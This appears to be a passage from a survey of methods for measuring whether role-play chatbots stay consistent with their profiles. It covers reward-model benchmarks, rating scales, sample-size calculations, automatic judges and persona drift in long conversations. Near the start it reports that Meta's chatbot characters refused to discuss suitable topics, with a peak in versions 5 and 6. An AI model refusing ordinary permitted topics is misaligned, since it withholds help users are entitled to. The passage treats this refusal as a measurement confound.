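They plausibly credit the annotation process for the improvement, but they also changed the training examples, the reward models and the annotators' questions between versions, and they show no version trained without the tags. By version 7, the model's score on a general test of instruction-following had also risen considerably, to 84.8%, so it may have become better at following instructions in general. Refusing to discuss a suitable topic also counts as a violation, and these refusals peaked in versions 5 and 6, so some of the later drop in violations may come from fewer refusals.

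A language model counted the violations, so the figures depend on what it classifies as a violation. They also depend on which conversations are tested. On a broader set, violations fell only from about 27% in version 1 to 16% in version 15. Meta's definition of a violation includes a wrong tone or a missing personality trait, so these figures are not comparable with the contradiction rates from Persona-Chat.

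Nie and colleagues conclude that engagement and faithfulness to the character don't have to conflict, since both improved. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, giving the model a profile made it less engaging, and GOLD's testers complained about a chatbot that talked too much about itself. The characters on Meta's apps may avoid this problem because annotators also chose the more engaging response, which would discourage the model from reciting its profile.

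### How well reward models judge role play

*RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a general reward model, trained on people's preferences between ordinary responses, can detect when a character breaks its profile. The test uses pairs of responses to the same profile and conversation. Three annotators compared each pair, and the researchers kept it only if one response was better in at least one respect and no worse in the others. The reward model was correct if it gave that response the higher score.

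| Judge | Average over seven categories | Role consistency |
|---|---|---|
| General reward models | 47–71% | 39–70% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 66.2% |
| RoleRM, trained on role play | 88.3% | 80.3% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the weakest reward models were no better than chance. The consistency scores move in steps of 1.4 points, which suggests that the category has only 71 pairs. A score of 60% on so few pairs could be luck, and the ten-point gap between RoleRM and the best general model is only seven pairs.

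Ding and colleagues trained RoleRM, which has 8 billion parameters, on rankings of five responses to the same context. Comparing only neighbours in the ranking didn't work, because the differences were too small and inconsistent. Comparing the best and worst responses with the others, or using every pair, worked better, and removing rankings on which annotators disagreed helped further. Some of RoleRM's lead is probably due to similarities between its training and test data, which share several sources and use similar criteria, although no example appears in both.

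Ding and colleagues argue against scoring separate qualities in role play, because annotators apply such scores inconsistently. Their annotators instead ranked each response as a whole, weighing faithfulness to the character against fluency, emotion and appeal. RoleRM's success supports overall rankings for role play in general, but role consistency was its weakest category. Like a thumbs up, an overall ranking may hide contradictions, since a vivid response that contradicts the profile can outrank a duller one that fits it. The researchers did not compare their rankings with answers to a separate yes-or-no question about contradictions.

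## Measuring profile consistency with yes-or-no judgements

To measure how well a model keeps to its profile, a developer can have raters judge each response as consistent or not. The usual score is the share of responses they judge consistent. For a profile $P$ and $T$ responses $r_1, \dots, r_T$, Abdulhai and colleagues write it as

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

where $J$ is 1 if the response is consistent with the profile and 0 if it is not. Two studies can both report a score of 80% and mean different things by it. One may count a response that has nothing to do with the profile as consistent while the other doesn't, and their raters may or may not have seen the profile.

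### Neutral responses

Much of what people say in a conversation is unrelated to a five-sentence profile. The table shows three invented chatbots, each with 100 responses.

| Chatbot | Contradict | Neutral | Reflect | Share without a contradiction | Share that reflects the profile | Average of −1, 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Balanced | 5 | 65 | 30 | 95% | 30% | 0.25 |
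| Self-absorbed | 20 | 20 | 60 | 80% | 60% | 0.40 |

The bland chatbot ranks first when raters answer "does this contradict the profile?" but last when they answer "does this reflect the profile?" The second question puts the self-absorbed chatbot first, even though it contradicts its profile most often. A three-way scale (contradicts, neutral, reflects) avoids this problem if the developer reports the share of ratings in each category. Averaging the ratings, as in Saggar and colleagues' evaluation, hides the contradictions again and would put the self-absorbed chatbot first.

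Lin, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents via Meta-Learning*, had 300 responses to Persona-Chat conversations rated on this scale. Under their instructions, if the character likes basketball, talking about basketball is consistent, saying "I hate basketball" is a contradiction, and talking about swimming is neutral. Generic answers such as "I am not sure" are usually neutral too. Replies written by people averaged only 0.234, so a good conversation partner scores far below the maximum of 1. A model with the profile in its context averaged 0.011.

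Kim, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Will I Sound Like Me?*, used the same scale with three raters for each of 250 examples. Their method favours words that would help a listener guess the speaker's profile, and it raised a model's average from 0.53 to 0.61. Both averages are well above the one for human-written replies in Lin and colleagues' study. The model may have talked about its profile more than people do, or the raters may have applied the scale differently, so averages from separate studies are hard to compare.

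### Whether raters see the profile

Occhipinti, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2023), in *PRODIGy*, tested how seeing a character's profile affects raters' preferences, using dialogues from film scripts. Six evaluators ranked five possible next lines for a character. One was the original line, one came from a model trained on the dialogues alone, and three came from models that also had the character's biography, personality type or gender. Each evaluator ranked lines for 50 dialogues with the profile hidden and 50 with it shown. The table shows how often they preferred each profile-based model's line to the dialogue-only model's.

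| What the model knew about the character | Profile hidden | Profile shown |
|---|---|---|
| Biography | 43.1% | 47.6% |
| Personality type | 45.0% | 49.6% |
| Gender | 45.4% | 44.0% |

Preferences shifted towards the models that knew the character's biography or personality type, but the plain model still won slightly more than half of the comparisons. Each percentage comes from at most 300 comparisons, so shifts of four or five points could be due to chance. However, the interviews afterwards support the result. Evaluators said they had often chosen the plain model's generic lines because they fit almost anywhere. When evaluators could see the profile, they clearly preferred lines that suited both the character and the conversation, sometimes even over the original.

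### LaMDA's yes-or-no questions

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of Google dialogue models that raters judged with several narrow questions instead of one broad one. Five paid workers answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether each response was sensible, specific and interesting. A sensible response made sense and did not contradict anything said earlier. If a worker did not find a response sensible, it automatically counted as neither specific nor interesting, and a response that was not specific could not be interesting. A response passed each test if at least three of the five workers said yes.

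The majority rule pushes pass rates away from 50%. If each worker independently has a 70% chance of calling a response sensible, the response passes 84% of the time, and if the chance is 30%, it passes 16% of the time. A model can therefore score 84% even if, for every response, three in ten workers would not call it sensible.

Thoppilan and colleagues also gave LaMDA two roles. In one, it pretended to be Mount Everest and taught facts about the mountain. In the other, it recommended music. The only preparation for the Everest role was an opening message in which the mountain introduced itself. Three workers judged each response. They saw a description of the role and decided whether an agent in that role would say it and whether it was helpful, which required it to be correct.

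| Model and role | Role-consistent | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned LaMDA as Everest | 91% | 65% |
| Same model before fine-tuning | 85% | 18% |
| Fine-tuned LaMDA recommending music | 89% | 57% |
| Same model before fine-tuning | 84% | 31% |

The four versions produced 600 messages in total, or about 150 each if the conversations were evenly divided. With so few messages, the gains of five and six points in role consistency could each be due to chance, but the gains in helpfulness are too large for that. Role consistency is also easy to satisfy, because a reply can stay in role without answering the question. When a user asked how tall the model was, the version without fine-tuning replied in the role of a mountain, calling itself the highest peak on Earth and telling the user they were "probably not worthy of such information yet", but it didn't give its height.

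### Blandness and the second measure

A chatbot can achieve perfect consistency by being boring, as Kim and colleagues point out, because the easiest way to avoid contradictions is to say nothing of substance. GenericBot, an earlier program that Thoppilan and colleagues cite, answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". It scores 70% on sensibleness, more than some large dialogue models of the time.

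Specificity exposes such a chatbot. If a user says they love Eurovision, "Me too" is sensible but not specific, because it would fit countless other conversations. "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" is both. LaMDA uses both qualities, along with interest, when it chooses among candidate responses. Its built-in classifier estimates the chance that workers would say yes to each question, and it sends the candidate with the highest value of

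$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

A bland candidate with chances of 95%, 10% and 5% gets 3.0, while a livelier one with 90%, 80% and 40% gets 3.9.

A model can be good at sensibleness but not specificity, or the reverse. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), users marked the responses that made no sense and those that were not specific to what they had said. They rated TextDavinci the most sensible model and Davinci the most specific, and were about equally inclined to continue talking to either. Specificity is also harder to judge. *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models* (2022) cites earlier work in which raters agreed 76% of the time on sensibleness and 66% on specificity. A plainly worded response is difficult to classify because it can still be closely tied to what came before.

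Rating whether a response is specific to the user's message is not quite enough for a chatbot with a profile, because a specific response may reveal nothing about the character. Kim and colleagues instead had raters score how engaging each response was on a four-point scale. The average rose slightly, from 2.48 to 2.55, so their model had not become more consistent by becoming duller. A more direct check is to ask the chatbot questions that the profile answers, such as whether the character has pets, and count how often its response matches the profile. A bland chatbot fails this test, and reciting the profile at every opportunity doesn't improve the score.

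### Yes-or-no labels against scores and comparisons

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, compared yes-or-no labels with scores and pairwise comparisons on the same conversations. Students held 100 conversations with each of four chatbots, averaging about 30 messages from both sides. Professional annotators then judged the conversations in four ways:

- With ABC-Eval, the researchers' own method, they marked whether each response showed any of 16 behaviours, such as contradicting an earlier message or ignoring the user.
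- They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including consistency.
- They gave each whole conversation a score from 1 to 5 on the same qualities.
- They compared two conversations and chose the better one for each quality.

Annotators agreed more on most yes-or-no labels than on most scores and comparisons. The researchers also tested how many of the six pairs of chatbots each method could tell apart at the 5% significance level, using 32 conversations per chatbot.

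| What annotators judged | Format | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts itself | Yes or no, per response | 5 of 6 |
| Repeats itself needlessly | Yes or no, per response | 3 of 6 |
| Contradicts the user | Yes or no, per response | 1 of 6 |
| Consistency | 1 to 5, per response | 2 of 6 |
| Consistency | 1 to 5, per conversation | 2 of 6 |
| Consistency | Choice between conversations | 1 of 6 |

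The number of judgements alone doesn't explain the advantage on self-contradiction, because the scores for single responses came from just as many. But the questions differed as well as the formats. "Consistency" covers several faults that the yes-or-no labels separate, and a chatbot may do better on one and worse on another. Annotators who applied the yes-or-no labels had also practised on three conversations with known answers and passed a test on the third, which may explain some of their agreement. For relevance, 1-to-5 scores for single responses distinguished three pairs of chatbots, while the labels for irrelevant responses and for ignoring the user each distinguished two. Asking about one clearly defined fault probably matters more than limiting the answer to yes or no.

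Annotators typically needed 15.2 minutes per conversation for the final set of yes-or-no labels and 19.9 minutes to score every response, but only 2.8 minutes to score the conversation as a whole. Finch and colleagues recommend whole-conversation scores for overall quality and yes-or-no labels for particular strengths and weaknesses. The annotators checked each chatbot only against what it and the user had said earlier, not against a profile.

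### How many responses to judge

Suppose raters judge 100 responses and find 80 consistent. If the responses are independent, the 95% interval for the true share is roughly

$$0.80 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{100}} = 0.80 \pm 0.08$$

so the model's true consistency could be anywhere from 72% to 88%. Such a small test can detect a serious problem but can't rank two similar models.

To distinguish a model that is 80% consistent from one that is 85% consistent, a developer needs about 900 responses from each:

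$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.85 \times 0.15)}{0.05^2} \approx 900$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 460 responses from each model, the expected difference would be twice its standard error, but the test would still miss it about half the time.

Testing both models on the same contexts can reduce the number of responses needed. If raters reach different verdicts on the two models' responses in 15% of contexts, about 470 contexts are enough. Taking many responses from one conversation increases the number, because a model that gets its role wrong is likely to do so in several responses. With ten responses per conversation and a correlation of 0.1 between their verdicts, the variance is $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$ times as large, so about 1,700 responses are needed instead of 900.

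### From responses to conversations

A developer can also count whole conversations, treating each as consistent only if no response contradicts the profile. If every response has an independent chance $c$ of a contradiction, the share of clean conversations with $n$ responses is

$$(1-c)^n$$

Finch and colleagues found self-contradictions in about 5% of responses from chatbots available in 2021. At a 5% rate, 60% of ten-response conversations and 36% of twenty-response conversations would contain no contradictions. Meta reported a 5.8% violation rate for version 8 of its chatbot characters, which would leave 30% of twenty-response conversations without a violation.

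A small drop in the share of responses that contradict the profile can therefore make many more conversations fully consistent. Reducing that share from 5% to 2% raises the proportion of twenty-response conversations without a contradiction from 36% to 67%. To raise it to 90%, the model could contradict its profile in only about one response in 190.

Real contradictions are unlikely to be independent. If a quarter of conversations had a contradiction rate of 20% and the rest had none, the overall rate would still be 5%, but about 75% of twenty-response conversations would be free of contradictions. The rate may also rise as a conversation continues. If it climbed steadily from 1% in the first response to 9% in the twentieth, a test that stopped after ten responses would find about 3%. Reporting the share of consistent responses, the share of conversations without contradictions, and the length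 of the conversations makes such patterns easier to notice.

### Automatic judges

Developers often use a language model as the judge because people can't label thousands of responses for every new version. *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025) checked such a judge's ratings against people's on 300 responses from training.

| | People said yes | People said no |
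|---|---|---|
| Judge said yes | 124 | 21 |
| Judge said no | 18 | 137 |

They agreed on 87% of the responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). However, the profile in this study described the user, and the model had to infer it from the conversation. The label also covered more than fit with the profile, because people answered yes only if a response was natural, relevant, logical, engaging and informative. The 87% is therefore only indirect evidence about judging whether a chatbot stays in character.

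Even a judge this accurate would be unreliable when contradictions are rare. Suppose 950 of 1,000 responses are consistent and the judge makes errors at the rates in the table. It would catch 43 of the 50 inconsistent responses but also reject 120 consistent ones. Measured consistency would be 84% instead of 95%, and about three quarters of the rejected responses would be consistent. The judge would still agree with people 87% of the time, but kappa would fall to 0.36, because a judge that always answered yes would be right 95% of the time.

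The judge's errors also shrink the differences between models. True rates of 80% and 85% would appear as 72.5% and 76.2%, and distinguishing them would take about 2,200 responses per model instead of 900. Extra automatic labels cost little, but they don't help if the judge makes different errors on different models, for example because it is more likely to approve responses written in one model's style. A developer therefore needs some human labels for each model.

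Abdulhai and colleagues validated their judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, on yes-or-no labels for three kinds of consistency. The judge compared each response with the profile, and separately with every earlier response from the same speaker. It also checked whether questions about the character had the same answers in the profile as in the conversation so far. People rated excerpts from 1 to 6, and the researchers counted ratings of 4 or more as consistent.

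| Agreement with people | Casual conversation | Student with a tutor | Patient with a therapist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response against profile | 74.6% | 90.0% | 88.2% |
| Response against earlier responses | 94.3% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| Answers to questions | 49.6% | 71.9% | 78.2% |

Two people agreed with each other 71% to 75% of the time, and the judge agreed with people at least as often on most of these checks. On questions about casual conversations, though, its agreement with people was about at chance level. The three measures can also differ widely for the same model. In casual conversation, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 99% consistent with its earlier responses but only 62% consistent with its profile, so it kept to a character that often didn't match the profile.

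Another problem with graded scores from an automatic judge is that they tend to cluster. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score role play from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including consistency with the profile. The averages for five models playing moral and immoral characters all fell between 4.29 and 4.80. Every model still scored lower on immoral characters, by 0.20 to 0.35 points. Some of that gap may arise because the average includes a score for avoiding toxic language, which a convincing villain might use. But the models also did worse with immoral characters in longer scenes that GPT-4o judged without that criterion. A test with mostly moral characters would therefore make a model look better at role play than it is.

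### Long conversations

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested seven models in conversations of more than 100 exchanges. The models played characters such as a vampire and the computer HAL 9000. In each conversation, the user either interviewed the character or wanted practical help, such as recipes or travel plans. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and asked the same test questions after each cut, which showed how conversation length changed the responses.

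An automatic judge scored the models from 1 to 5 on style, knowledge of the character and ability to stay in character. All three scores fell as the conversations went on, and they fell further when the user wanted practical help. The responses gradually became more like those of the same model without a profile. The conversations fitted easily within the models' context limits, so the profile was still in the context when the models drifted from it. One of the researchers checked 250 of the judge's ratings across all the tests and agreed with the judge at a kappa of 0.65.

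Training can reduce this drift. Abdulhai and colleagues used their yes-or-no judgements of consistency with the profile as rewards and tested the results in conversations of 10 to 60 messages. PPO made an 8-billion-parameter model more consistent than SFT or KTO did in all three settings, and its consistency stayed high in the longer conversations. The test favours PPO because the same kind of automatic judgement supplied both the rewards and the scores, but people who read ten of the new conversations also found an improvement.

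Comparing each response with all earlier ones becomes a stricter test as a conversation grows, because a single conflict makes the response inconsistent. A speaker's thirtieth response is compared with 29 others. If the judge wrongly reported a conflict in 1% of comparisons, it would reject a quarter of consistent thirtieth responses. Most of the models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested scored above 90% on this measure, so their judge probably made this error much less often.

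Comparing each response with a fixed profile can also penalise realistic change. Abdulhai and colleagues wanted to stop simulated patients from recovering after a few messages, but they acknowledge that people change their minds and manner over time. If the profile describes a patient as hopeless, a judge may mark the first hopeful response as inconsistent, whether it comes after two messages or sixty.
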